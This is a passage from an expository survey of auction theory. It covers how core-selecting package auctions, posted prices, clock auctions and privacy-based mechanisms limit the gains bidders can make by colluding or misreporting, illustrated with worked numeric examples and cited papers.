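The proof starts from what the core guarantees to everyone outside S. Suppose the members submit some bids, true or false, and the seller chooses allocation x. The seller and the outsiders could create V(N∖S) without the coalition, so in the core they must get at least that much. What they get is the outsiders' bids on x plus whatever S pays. The coalition therefore pays at least

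V(N∖S) − Σ b_j(x), summing over the outsiders j.

The coalition's own bids affect this minimum only through the choice of x. Its true profit is the members' true value for x less their payments, so it is at most

Σ v_i(x) (over S) + Σ b_j(x) (over the outsiders) − V(N∖S).

The first two terms sum to the total x would have if S bid honestly. That sum is at most V*(N), the highest such total, so the limit holds.

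The limit also holds if members pay each other, since these payments cancel out of the joint profit. It still holds if they trade items afterwards, because trading only produces another feasible allocation, whose total value can't exceed V*(N).

This limit removes the profit that losing bidders made under the Vickrey rule. In that example, bidders 2 and 3 valued one item each at 2, but they won both items and paid nothing by bidding 10 each. Their joint marginal contribution was zero, so they cannot earn anything in any core-selecting auction. With the same bids, they would pay at least 10 in total.

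The same holds for any coalition whose members would all lose with honest bids, because V*(N) then equals V(N∖S). Under a core-selecting rule, this protection holds whatever the bidders' values are, whereas under the Vickrey rule it required goods to be substitutes for the outsiders.

### How much is left to gain

A coalition's gain from misreporting is its new profit less what it would have earned honestly. The gain is therefore at most

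V*(N) − V(N∖S) − (joint profit of S with honest bids).

In the running example, suppose the rule charges bidders 2 and 3 5 each when all three bid their honest values of 10:

| Coalition | Joint marginal contribution | Profit with honest bids | Most it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bidders 1 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
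| All three | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Bidder 3 is in the same position as bidder 2. The two winners can't gain together, because they already earn everything the core allows them. But all three bidders can gain 10 if bidder 1 stays away in return for a payment and the others take both items for almost nothing.

The limit gives weak protection when the colluders are each other's main competition. In an earlier auction of two identical units, A and B raised their joint profit from 4 to 17 by withdrawing their losing bids. The Vickrey payments in that auction were in the core, so some core-selecting rules charge the same payments and allow the same gain. The limit doesn't prevent this because A and B's joint marginal contribution was also 17.

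The limit also depends on the outsiders' bids rather than their values. If bidder 1 shades its bid for the pair from 10 to 6, as it might under pay-as-bid, the limit for bidders 2 and 3 rises from 10 to 14.

### Shills and consortiums

The same limit applies to a single bidder using several names, who can earn at most what they would earn by bidding honestly under one name in a Vickrey auction. Day and Milgrom prove that, among auctions that pick the highest total bid and charge no bidder more than they bid, only core-selecting auctions have this property.

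The argument relies on the seller not knowing who is behind the bids. Any set S of bidders might be one company using several names, whose value for each package is the highest total those names bid when the package is split among them. Bidding under one name in a Vickrey auction, that company would earn V(N) − V(N∖S). If using several names must never earn the company more, the payoffs of S can add up to at most this amount, which is the core inequality for S. Since S could be any set, every core inequality must hold.

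Csóka (2026) shows in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* that bidders who secretly coordinate separate bids in a pay-as-bid auction can't earn more than they could by entering openly as one consortium.

Suppose the consortium bids, for each package, the highest total its members' separate bids would have offered for the parts. The seller then faces the same totals as before and sells the same items to the group for the same money. The members can divide the items and the cost as they would have in secret. This works whatever the outsiders bid, so the consortium doesn't need to know their bids.

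The Vickrey rule fails this test, since entering as a consortium would cost bidders 2 and 3 in the running example an extra 10.

For other core-selecting rules, the profit limit gives a similar result, but only if the consortium knows the outside bids. As the next theorem shows, it can then choose a bid that earns the full joint marginal contribution. A secret coalition can't earn more than that.

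Consortiums can still do harm under Csóka's argument. If two bidders value a painting at 10 and 8 and the next bid is 3, they can join forces and win it for about 3. Csóka suggests that small consortiums need not do much damage to first-price competition when enough outside bidders remain, but says this intuition is hard to turn into useful general theorems.

### What one bidder can gain alone

A single bidder can profit by at most its Vickrey payoff, V*(N) − V(N∖i). This limit gives a short proof of Day and Milgrom's result that a discount of exactly that size is a best reply if the seller breaks ties in the bidder's favour.

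After the discount, the best total that includes the bidder falls to V(N∖i), the best total without it. The bidder wins this tie and pays no more than its bid, which is below its value by the full discount, so it earns at least its Vickrey payoff. It can't earn more, even by bidding under extra names, because the profit limit covers those names too.

In the running example, bidder 2's Vickrey payoff is 10, so its best reply to honest bids is to bid just above zero. It then pays almost nothing, and bidder 3 has to pay almost 10 to keep the total above bidder 1's offer. Bidder 3 can do the same to bidder 2. Under the rule that charges 5 and 5 for honest bids, and ignoring pennies, their profits are:

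| | Bidder 3 bids 10 | Bidder 3 bids just above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 bids 10 | 5 each | 0 for bidder 2, 10 for bidder 3 |
| Bidder 2 bids just above 0 | 10 for bidder 2, 0 for bidder 3 | 0 each |

If both try for the full discount, bidder 1 wins the two items, and they each lose the 5 they would have earned by bidding honestly. The allocation's value also drops from 20 to 10. So even if a rule leaves the two bidders nothing to gain from the seller, each may still be tempted to take money from the other.

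A core division is *bidder-optimal* if no bidder could get more without another getting less. Day and Milgrom also show that if each bidder subtracts its payoff in any such division from its true values, the resulting bids are an equilibrium in every core-selecting auction. In the running example, bidders 2 and 3 could bid 5 and 5, 7 and 3, or any other pair that adds up to 10.

These bids are stable because every bidder belongs to some coalition that has reached its joint limit. Otherwise, the bidder could get more without anyone else getting less. When a coalition has reached its limit, the best allocation for everyone outside it ties with the current winning allocation, so a bidder in the coalition can't lower its bid further and still be sure of its items. Each bidder therefore earns the most it can against the others' bids.

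The result assumes that bidders know each other's values, and there are many other equilibria. Beck and Ott prove that, in bidder-optimal auctions, any allocation that leaves no valuable goods unsold can arise in some equilibrium, with any payments that leave no bidder with a loss. They therefore advise caution about conclusions that rest on one equilibrium.

### Which core prices to charge

Since a bidder's best possible profit is its Vickrey payoff under every core-selecting rule, the rule can only change what the bidder earns by being honest. The most that bidder i can gain by misreporting is

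(its Vickrey payoff) − (its honest profit) = p_i − (its Vickrey payment).

The rule must therefore charge a bidder less to weaken its incentive to misreport. From this, Day and Milgrom also prove that a core-selecting rule is bidder-optimal exactly when no other core-selecting rule can reduce some bidders' incentives to misreport without increasing another's. If the Vickrey payments are in the core, they are the only bidder-optimal choice, and no bidder can gain by misreporting while the others are honest.

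When the Vickrey payments are outside the core, many bidder-optimal payments may exist. Day and Raghavan propose choosing those that give the seller the least revenue, because this minimizes the sum of the winners' possible gains. Adding up the formula above over all the winners shows that this sum is total payments minus total Vickrey payments, and the Vickrey payments don't depend on the rule.

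A small sum can still fall entirely on one bidder. In the earlier auction that Carol, Dan and Erin won with bids of 4, 1 and 7, any discount for Dan costs each of the others the same amount:

| | Carol pays | Dan pays | Erin pays | Revenue | Sum of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey payments (outside the core) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Minimum revenue in the core | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
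| Dan gets his full discount | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The minimum-revenue rule charges Dan his whole bid, as a first-price auction would, and charges the other two bidders their Vickrey prices, so only Dan has an incentive to misreport.

Bosshard and Seuken object to the rule on these grounds. They construct auctions in which a bidder that wants a single item can earn exponentially more by also bidding on a huge number of packages it has no use for, even under a minimum-revenue rule. Such a rule can set one bidder's payment as high as its bid "for no good reason".

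The sum of individual gains doesn't show what groups can gain either. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, by Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, gives an example with three items. The winners, here called Jack, Kim and Leo, bid 20 each for A, B and C respectively. Seven others make one bid each: 10 for A, 10 for B, 10 for C, 28 for A and B, 26 for A and C, 23 for B and C, and 41 for all three.

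The Vickrey payments are 10 each, a total of 30, but the core requires at least 41. The *Vickrey-nearest* rule, which countries have used in spectrum auctions, picks the minimum-revenue payments closest to the Vickrey payments. Here it charges Jack 14, Kim 14 and Leo 13. If these bids are honest, a coalition can gain at most what it pays now less the lowest joint payment that the core allows it:

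| Coalition | Pays now | Least it could pay | Most it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Kim | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Leo | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Jack and Kim | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Jack and Leo | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Kim and Leo | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| All three | 41 | 41 | 0 |

Kim and Leo can gain their 4 by bidding 12 and 11. They still win (with a tie) and pay 23 between them. But the losing bid of 41 for everything still stands, so Jack must now pay 18. The seller's revenue stays at 41, and Jack pays for Kim and Leo's entire gain.

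### Small changes to a bid

Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, question whether a bidder's largest possible gain matters much in practice. To get it, the bidder must lower its bid until it barely wins, where a tiny change in someone else's bid would make it lose the items. A small reduction is much safer because it almost always saves money. It rarely makes the bidder lose, and when it does, the bidder misses little profit because it was only just winning before the reduction.

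They therefore look at how much a winner saves for each dollar it takes off its bid. In the running example, with bids of b₂ and b₃ that are each at most 10 and together at least 10, the Vickrey-nearest rule charges bidder 2

(10 + b₂ − b₃)/2.

Each dollar off its bid saves it 50 cents, and costs bidder 3 the same amount. The pair's total payment stays at 10.

Erdil and Klemperer propose *reference rules*, which pick the minimum-revenue payments closest to some reference payments that don't depend on the winners' bids. Suppose the reference payments are 5 and 5, and bidder 3 bids 10:

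| Bidder 2's bid | Price under Vickrey-nearest | Price with a reference of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Just above 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reference rule, bidder 2 saves nothing until its bid falls below 5, and then it saves a dollar for each further dollar it cuts. Its largest possible gain is 5 under either rule, but under the reference rule it has to take a much bigger risk to gain anything.

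Erdil and Klemperer study auctions of two items in which each bidder bids on one package. They prove that some reference rule does at least as well as Vickrey-nearest for every set of values, when rules are judged by the sum of the winners' savings per dollar cut from their bids. The reference may depend on the losing bids, and it may also reflect a goal such as charging similar prices for identical packages.

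Erdil and Klemperer cite experiments in which minimum-revenue core payments were about ten times the Vickrey payments, so the choice of payment rule could shift as much as 90% of the total from some winners to others.

No core-selecting rule removes these small incentives in every auction. *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) proves that, for any such rule and any number of winners w ≥ 2, there is an auction where some winner's price rises by at least 1 − 1/w dollars for each extra dollar it bids. With ten winners, that is at least 90 cents, close to the full dollar by which a winner's price rises in a first-price auction.

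### Does revenue rise with the bids?

Day and Milgrom's 2007 draft includes a further theorem, that the seller's minimum revenue in the core never falls when bids rise. This would matter because a seller whose revenue can fall has a reason to disqualify bidders after seeing their bids. But the theorem is false, as Jack's auction shows. Suppose he starts with a bid of 10 for A and raises it, while everyone else's bids stay the same:

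| Jack's bid | Jack pays | Kim pays | Leo pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 44 |
| 11 | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 42 |
| 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 41 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |

Jack and Kim together must pay at least 28 because of the losing offer for A and B, and Jack and Leo together at least 26 because of the losing offer for A and C. Each extra dollar Jack pays lets Kim and Leo each pay a dollar less. When Jack bids only 10, the rule can't charge him more than that, so Kim and Leo must each make up the full difference.

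The seller could also profit by disqualifying Jack after he bids 20. The rival bid of 10 for A would win in his place, the payments would become 10, 18 and 16, and revenue would rise from 41 to 44.

The error in the proof is easy to miss. It writes the seller's minimum revenue as the lowest value of V(N) − Σ π_i that the core inequalities allow. Raising V(N) makes this expression larger, and raising V(S) for a smaller set of bidders tightens the inequalities, so the proof concludes that revenue can't fall. But V(N) also appears inside the inequalities:

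Σ π_i ≤ V(N) − V(N∖S), summing over the bidders in S.

Raising V(N) loosens all the core constraints, and the winners' total discount may grow by more than V(N). When Jack's bid rises from 10 to 20, V(N) rises by 10, from 50 to 60, but the total discount rises by 13, from 6 to 19. The argument does work for a losing bidder who raises its bids without displacing the winners, because V(N) stays the same.

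Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity*, proves that with three or more goods, revenue can fall when bids rise under any rule that always picks bidder-optimal payments, not just a minimum-revenue rule. This cannot happen with two goods or when bidder submodularity holds.

### Bidding above value

In the examples so far, bidders gained by bidding below their values. Under a minimum-revenue rule, a bidder can also gain by bidding above its value on a package it doesn't expect to win. Suppose bidder 2 in the running example keeps its honest bid of 10 for one item but bids 19 for the pair, which is also worth only 10 to it.

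Bidders 2 and 3 still win one item each, since 20 is more than 19. But without bidder 3, the seller could now get 19 from bidder 2, so bidder 3 must pay at least 19 − 10 = 9. The two winners still need to pay only 10 in total. The Vickrey-nearest rule charges bidder 2 0.50 and bidder 3 the other 9.50.

Bidder 2's false bid makes bidder 3 appear to impose a higher cost on the other bidders, so bidder 3 pays more of the joint payment. Bidder 2 earns 9.50, which is still within its profit limit of 10. The false bid is also risky. If bidder 1 bid 15 for the pair and bidder 3 bid only 5 for its item, bidder 2 would win both items, pay 15 and lose 5.

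In *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions*, Ott and Beck (2013) prove that every such auction has equilibria with overbidding when bidders know each other's values. These equilibria can give the seller more revenue than those in which bidders shade their bids. For example, suppose bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 for one item and 20 for the pair. Each then pays 10, the seller collects 20, and neither can do better by changing its own bids. Ott and Beck point out that earlier studies of bidders with incomplete information missed overbidding because they restricted the bids bidders could make.

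Núñez and Robles (2024), in *Overbidding and underbidding in package allocation problems*, show that if a rule always picks the allocation with the highest total bid and bidders can never gain by overbidding, it must charge each winner at least its Vickrey payment and at most its bid. All core-selecting rules meet this condition, but bidder 2's false bid for the pair shows that it isn't enough to prevent gains from overbidding.

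### Using what the seller already knows

A seller who knows something about the bidders' values can sometimes remove these incentives without leaving the core. The Vickrey payment compares the auction with one in which bidder i bids zero on everything. But if the seller knows that i's values can't be that low, it can make the comparison with the lowest values that i could have. Bidder i then pays

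(lowest total consistent with what the seller knows about i) − (the others' bids on x*).

Prasad and colleagues call this the weakest-type price. Honest bidding is still best, as under the Vickrey rule, because the price doesn't depend on i's own bid.

Suppose the seller in the running example knows that bidders 2 and 3 each value an item at 5 or more. If bidder 2 had the lowest possible value, the total would be 5 + 10 = 15, so bidder 2 pays 15 − 10 = 5. Bidder 3 also pays 5. These are the same payments as before, but now neither bidder can gain, whether alone or together with the other.

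This gets around the impossibility result that, when the seller knows nothing about the values, a strategy-proof auction can select the core only if the Vickrey payments are in it. Prasad and colleagues prove more generally that, if the set of possible values is closed and convex (it includes its own boundary and every average of its members), a strategy-proof core-selecting auction exists if and only if the weakest-type prices are in the core. When they are, there may be infinitely many such auctions.

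In that case, Prasad and colleagues recommend the lowest-revenue core payments that are at least as high as every weakest-type price. They prove that this choice gives the smallest possible sum of individual incentives to misreport. In Jack's auction, suppose the seller knows that Kim values B at 17 or more and Leo values C at 15 or more:

| | Jack | Kim | Leo | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-nearest payments | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
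| Weakest-type prices | 10 | 17 | 15 | 42 |
| Recommended payments | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 |

Jack has to pay 11 rather than 10 because he and Kim must pay 28 between them. His possible gain falls from 4 to 1. Kim and Leo can no longer save anything, alone or together, because each already pays the lowest value the seller would believe.

They also pay more than before, even though they bid honestly. The method depends on the seller's information being right. If Kim actually valued B at 16, she would not buy it at 17.

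### When bidders can also sell

When bidders can sell as well as buy, the Vickrey payoffs can fall outside the core even with a single good, as an earlier section noted. In an example from Rostek and Yoder, the seller has one divisible unit. Two keen bidders value the good at 4 per unit at first, and a third bidder values it at 2 per unit. For all three, the value of a further unit falls by 1 for each unit they gain and rises by 1 for each they give up. The best plan gives each keen bidder one unit, with the third bidder selling one of its own.

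This plan creates a value of 4.5. The Vickrey rule gives each bidder 0.75 and the seller 2.25, so the seller and one keen bidder get 3 together, but they could make 3.5 by trading only with each other. The other two bidders together earn 1.5, although their joint marginal contribution is only 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. If those two were one company bidding under two names, it would earn 0.5 more than under a single name.

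Bidders in these auctions can also create value by trading among themselves without the seller, which adds new core inequalities. Rostek and Yoder prove that the Vickrey rule always satisfies these inequalities, so no group of bidders would do better by staying away and trading privately. But the seller may do better by staying away, because its revenue can be negative. Even then, if no group containing the seller and at least one bidder could do better by dealing only with each other, bidding under extra names is unprofitable and revenue doesn't fall when more bidders take part.

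## Can an auction remove the incentive for coalitions to misreport?

The answer depends mainly on whether the colluders can pay each other. There are three common requirements:

- An auction is *weakly* group strategy-proof if no joint misreport makes every member of the coalition strictly better off.
- It is *strongly* group strategy-proof if no joint misreport makes one member better off without making another worse off.
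- It meets the *side-payment* version if no joint misreport raises the members' total profit. Colluders who can pay each other can share any such increase so that all of them gain.

An auction that meets the side-payment version is also strongly group strategy-proof, and one that is strongly group strategy-proof is also weakly so.

A second-price auction of one item meets only the weak requirement. With bids of 10 and 8, the winner gains 8 if the loser bids zero, while the loser still gets nothing. This violates the strong and side-payment versions. The weak version holds because only one bidder can win the item and everyone else earns zero, so two colluders can never both gain.

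With several items, even the weak version can fail. Two losing bidders who each valued an item at 2 gained 2 apiece by bidding 10. Bidders A and B also both profited by withdrawing their losing second bids.

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, show how little the strong version protects against colluders who can pay each other. Suppose a digital product costs 100 to make, and the seller splits the cost equally among the largest group of buyers who are all willing to pay their share. One buyer values the product at 0.99, 98 buyers value it at 1, and one values it at 100. With honest bids, only the last buyer gets the product, for 100. If the first buyer bids 1 instead, everyone gets it for 1. The last buyer then gains 99 and can easily cover the first buyer's loss of 0.01.

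| Joint misreport | Members' gains | Versions violated |
|---|---|---|
| One item: the loser bids zero | 8 and 0 | Strong and side-payment |
| Shared cost: the first buyer bids 1 | 99 and −0.01 | Side-payment only |
| Two items: both losers bid 10 | 2 and 2 | All three |

A seller can repair the second-price auction in theory with a small change. With probability ε, Goldberg and Hartline's seller picks a bidder at random and offers the item at a random price, and otherwise runs the usual auction. A loser who bids zero to help the winner now gives up a small chance of buying the item for less than it is worth to them. If ε is 1% and the random price is uniform between 0 and 20, a loser who values the item at 8 gives up 0.008 on average, while the winner gains 7.92, so a side payment of one cent would be enough to restore the collusion.

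This repair also fails if the colluders randomise. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 9 and 1, and ε is negligible. If the top two each draw a bid at random between 1 and 2, each wins half the time. Their expected profits are at least 4 and 3.5, compared with 1 and 0 if they bid honestly.

### Why efficiency gets in the way

Under Ausubel and Milgrom's uniqueness result, the Vickrey rule is the only strategy-proof auction rule that always chooses the most valuable allocation and charges losers nothing. It violates the strong version even with one item. Could a seller do better by charging or paying losers?

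Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, prove that the incentive to misreport can't be removed for colluders who can pay each other. They study a public project that should go ahead if people's values for it, which may be negative, add up to at least zero. Suppose three people value the project at −3, 1 and 1. It should not go ahead, but it does if the last two each claim a value of 3. Under the Vickrey rule, neither of them pays anything, because the project would still go ahead if one of their two reports were removed, so each gains 1.

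An efficient and strategy-proof mechanism must pay each person i an amount h_i that depends only on the others' reports, plus the total of everyone else's stated values if the project goes ahead. Negative payments are taxes. Varying h_i gives all the possible payment rules.

To see why none of them works, suppose persons 1 and 2 collude and state values of w₁ and w₂, while everyone else's reports add up to zero. The pair receives

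w₁ + w₂ + h₁(w₂) + h₂(w₁) if the project goes ahead, and

h₁(w₂) + h₂(w₁) if it does not.

If joint misreports are never to be profitable, this total can change only when the decision changes. Otherwise, the pair would choose whichever reports brought in more money for the same decision. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) uses similar reasoning to show that a cartel behaves like a single bidder, since it always gets a given allocation as cheaply as possible.

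For any two values of w₂, a low enough w₁ stops the project in both cases, so h₁ must be the same for both. Therefore h₁ is constant, and so is h₂. When the project goes ahead, the pair then receives an extra dollar for every dollar it adds to its stated values, so it gains by exaggerating.

The same steps rule out an efficient auction of one item to two bidders, even if the losers may pay or receive money.

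Green and Laffont prove that the problem remains even if the mechanism only has to resist single bidders and coalitions of one fixed size, such as five. The problem disappears if the seller knows exactly who is colluding with whom, because the seller can then treat each coalition as one bidder.

Collusion also becomes less profitable in large populations if the colluders don't know the other reports. A small coalition can change the decision only when everyone else's values nearly cancel out. With 10,000 other people whose values average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, their total falls in a given interval of length 1 near zero only about 0.4% of the time. Green and Laffont show that under the Vickrey rule, as the population N grows, it becomes very unlikely that any coalition much smaller than √N can gain more than a fixed amount per member, but this doesn't protect an auction with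 only a handful of bidders.

### Why side payments lead to posted prices

A seller willing to give up efficiency can prevent collusion with side payments by posting a take-it-or-leave-it price for each bidder before seeing any bids. Each bid then affects only the bidder who makes it, so a coalition of any size does best when all its members bid honestly.

Goldberg and Hartline prove that when each bidder wants one thing and either gets it or doesn't, an auction prevents every pair from gaining on average by misreporting together exactly when each bidder's chance of winning with a given bid is the same whatever the others bid. If the auction uses no lotteries, this means posted prices. Protecting against pairs therefore also protects against larger coalitions.

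To see why, suppose bidder i values an item at v but raises its bid to b. This may increase its chance of winning, but it pays at most b for something worth v, so its expected loss is at most

(b − v) × (the increase in its chance of winning).

If no pair can profit, a partner j can't gain more than this. Now split the raise into k equal steps, and apply the same limit to each step as if i's true value were the bid at the start of that step. Adding up the steps, j's gain is at most

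(b − v)/k × (the total increase in i's chance of winning).

If i raises its bid from 8 to 9 in 100 steps, j can gain at most 0.01. With a million steps the limit is 0.000001, and it keeps shrinking toward zero as the number of steps grows, so j can't gain at all. The same argument works for lowering a bid, so j's profit can't depend on i's bid.

A weaker requirement can also lead to posted prices. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) study the fees that users pay to have their transactions processed, and require mechanisms to resist only collusion that each participant would willingly and honestly join. With a single bidder, a mechanism is incentive-compatible and resists such collusion exactly when it is a posted price that isn't too high.

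Posted prices can waste much of the possible value. Suppose a posted-price auction of one item to three bidders always achieves at least half of the best possible value. If only one bidder values the item at 1 and the others value it at 0, that bidder must win at least half the time. Its chance of winning can't depend on the other bids, so it must still win at least half the time when all three value the item at 1. The same holds for each bidder, so the three chances add up to at least 1.5, which is impossible because the chances of winning a single item can't add up to more than 1. With enough bidders, the same argument rules out guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best value.

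Posted prices also limit the revenue a seller can guarantee. Suppose the seller has unlimited copies and knows only that each bidder's value lies between 1 and h. Goldberg and Hartline prove that no posted-price auction can guarantee more than 1/ln h of what the best single price would earn. If h is 1,000, this limit is about a seventh.

### What happens when items run out?

Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (previously titled *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*), find that colluders can profit under posted prices when there aren't enough items for everyone who accepts. Goldberg and Hartline's theorem is about different auctions, so the two results are consistent.

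Suppose a seller offers one item at a price of 5 and draws lots if several people accept. Mia values the item at 9, Ned at 3 and Olga at 7. If everyone is honest, Mia and Olga accept, so Mia wins half the time and expects a profit of 2. Ned can collude with Mia by accepting too and passing her the item if he wins. The pair then get it two-thirds of the time and expect a joint profit of 2.67, while Olga's chance falls from a half to a third.

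Ned's bid affects Olga's chance of winning, so this auction isn't a posted price in Goldberg and Hartline's sense, even though the price never changes.

Drawing lots also causes problems when colluders can't pass items on. Suppose Ned values the item at 6 and Olga stays away. If Mia and Ned both accept, together they earn either 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.50. If Ned declines, they earn 4 for certain.

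To satisfy the theorem, the seller could pick one person at random before anyone bids and make the offer only to that person. Nobody could then affect anyone else's chance of getting the item. But the item would go unsold whenever the seller picked someone who valued it at less than 5. If colluders can pass items on, they can still gain by misreporting, because Ned could accept on Mia's behalf when he is picked. Once resale is possible, the seller needs enough items for everyone who accepts.

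Cartels sometimes hold a private auction among their members, known as a knockout, to decide who gets the item. The seller can also run the knockout itself. Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, shows that a seller of one good maximises worst-case revenue by posting a price and running an efficient knockout. If the colluders maximise their joint profit, posting the price alone does equally well.

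### Clock auctions

A clock auction can be weakly group strategy-proof even where the Vickrey rule is not. The seller raises the prices it quotes to bidders, and a bidder may leave at any time but can't return. The auction ends when the seller can serve everyone who remains, and each pays the last price they were quoted. When a buyer runs the auction, it lowers the prices instead.

In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal (2019) prove that when bidders have only one acceptable outcome, a coalition can't make all its members strictly better off by misreporting. Until the first coalition member departs from honest bidding, the auction runs exactly as it would have without collusion. If that member leaves while the price is still at or below its value, it earns nothing. If it stays after the price has passed its value, it can't make a profit, because the price never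 comes back down. Honest bidding would have earned it at least zero, so it can't be strictly better off.

Suppose bidder 1 values a pair of items at 10, and bidders 2 and 3 value one item each at 2. The seller gradually raises the price of a single item and charges bidder 1 twice that price for the pair. At a price of 2 per item, bidders 2 and 3 leave, and bidder 1 wins the pair for 4. To outlast bidder 1, bidders 2 and 3 would have to stay in until the price reached 5, and each would pay 5 for an item worth 2. In a Vickrey auction, they could have won both items for nothing.

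The drawback is that the wrong bidders may win. If bidders 2 and 3 value an item at 7 and 4, they should both win, because their total of 11 exceeds bidder 1's 10. But bidder 3 leaves at 4 and bidder 1 leaves when the price reaches 5. Bidder 2 then wins one item and the other goes unsold, so the allocation is worth only 7. Milgrom and Segal show that a clock auction can't always find the best allocation if the bidders aren't substitutes.

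Clock auctions don't meet the strong version, because a loser can help a winner by leaving early. The guarantee also doesn't cover bidders like A and B, who would each accept either one or two units.

The FCC's incentive auction used a clock with falling prices to buy broadcasting rights from television stations for about $10.1 billion. A Vickrey auction was impractical because the FCC couldn't compute the best allocation precisely enough. With 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the totals used to calculate a station's payment would change that payment by 20 times the average station's value.

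In five simulations of a smaller version of the problem, the value lost by taking stations off the air averaged about 5% above the minimum under the clock auction. It paid stations 24% less than the Vickrey rule would have, and took less than 1.5 hours of computing time instead of more than 90 days.

### When a small incentive is acceptable

Goldberg and Hartline also design auctions that coalitions can only rarely manipulate. To sell unlimited copies of a product, the seller counts how many bidders would pay each price on a list. The seller then rounds each count down to the nearest mark on a randomly placed scale, where each mark is double the previous one, and picks the price with the highest estimated revenue.

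If 1,000 bidders would pay a certain price, a coalition of five can change the rounded count, and so the estimate for that price, only if a rounding mark falls between about 995 and 1,005. The chance of this is about 1.4%. If the prices on the list also double at each step, the seller always earns at least a quarter of what the best single price would earn.

A similar auction for k identical units achieves, on average, at least 1/32 of the best possible value. The chance that a coalition of t bidders can manipulate it is at most proportional to t/k. These are worst-case guarantees, but they show how much a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' values may have to give up.

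In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar limit how much a coalition can gain by misreporting, rather than how often it can gain. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). Researchers developed this idea to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of lying. If a person's payoffs are never negative, one changed report can multiply their expected payoff by at most exp(ε), as the lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) explain.

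Changing one report multiplies a bidder's expected payoff by at most exp(ε), so a coalition of t bidders that changes all its reports can multiply it by at most exp(εt). With ε = 0.01, a bidder who expects 10 from honest bidding could expect at most 10.10 by lying alone, 10.51 in a coalition of five and 16.49 in a coalition of fifty.

Suppose a seller of a digital product chooses between prices of 5 and 10, and nobody values the product at more than 10. There are 600 bidders who would pay 5, of whom 290 would also pay 10, so the revenues would be 3,000 and 2,900. The seller chooses each price p with probability proportional to

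exp(ε × revenue at p / 20).

The 20 is twice the most that one bidder can change the revenue at either price, which makes the choice ε-differentially private. With ε = 0.01, the seller picks the price of 5 about 51.2% of the time.

Suppose five bidders who value the product at 10 pretend they would pay only 5. The revenue at a price of 10 appears to fall to 2,850, so the seller picks a price of 5 about 51.9% of the time. Each colluder's expected profit rises from 2.56 to 2.59, an increase of about 1.2%, which is well below the limit of 5.1%.

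The drawback of this protection is that the seller chooses the price almost at random. The problem is smaller in larger auctions, where differences in revenue are larger. With 100 times as many bidders in the same proportions, the seller would pick the better price 99.3% of the time, and the limit on what five colluders could gain would stay the same.

Privacy alone gives bidders little reason to be honest, since lying can't hurt them much either. In this example they do have a reason, because anyone who reports a value below the chosen price doesn't get the product. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) extends the same method of choosing outcomes to auctions of several items.

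### Using what colluders know

Colluders often know a lot about their rivals' values, and a seller can try to use this knowledge instead of fighting the collusion. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* (Micali and Valiant, 2008) considers a coalition that knows how to sell all the goods to the outsiders for at least 1/k of the most the outsiders could value them at. The paper's auction rewards the coalition for using this knowledge. In expectation, it achieves about 1/(2k) of the best possible value for all the bidders, and its revenue is about 1/(2k) of the best possible value for the outsiders.

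If the coalition can estimate each outsider's value to within a factor of two, both fractions are a quarter. Outsiders still do best by bidding honestly. Micali and Valiant prove that no deterministic version can usefully exploit the coalition's knowledge, so the auction has to use randomness. If there is no coalition, the auction still achieves at least half the value and revenue of a backup auction the seller chose in advance.

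In *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, Chen, Micali and Valiant (2010) allow any number of secret coalitions and invite them to declare themselves. Each bidder names its partners, the goods its coalition wants, and a plan for distributing all the goods among the bidders at stated prices. If a bidder names a partner who doesn't name it in return, the bidder pays a fine and the auction stops.

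Suppose Pia has no partners and proposes to keep a lamp for 40 and sell a rug to Quentin for 60. Her plan is worth 100, and the next best plan is worth 70. The seller almost always selects the best plan, then flips a coin. On heads, Pia gets the goods she asked for, free of charge. On tails, she gets the lamp and the seller offers Quentin the rug for 60.

If Quentin accepts, Pia receives his 60 and pays the seller 70, so her profit is 40 + 60 − 70 = 30. If he refuses, she must pay the 60 herself as well as the 70, and loses 90. Exaggerating what other bidders will pay is therefore risky. (These figures ignore tiny payments that break ties.)

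Chen and colleagues prove that, if all bidders and coalitions avoid clearly inferior strategies, the expected value of the allocation plus the seller's expected revenue is at least about a sixth of the "maximum known welfare". This is the highest total value that any one bidder or coalition could be sure of achieving if it distributed the goods itself. The guarantee covers only the sum, and the seller can't count on any meaningful revenue if all the bidders collude.

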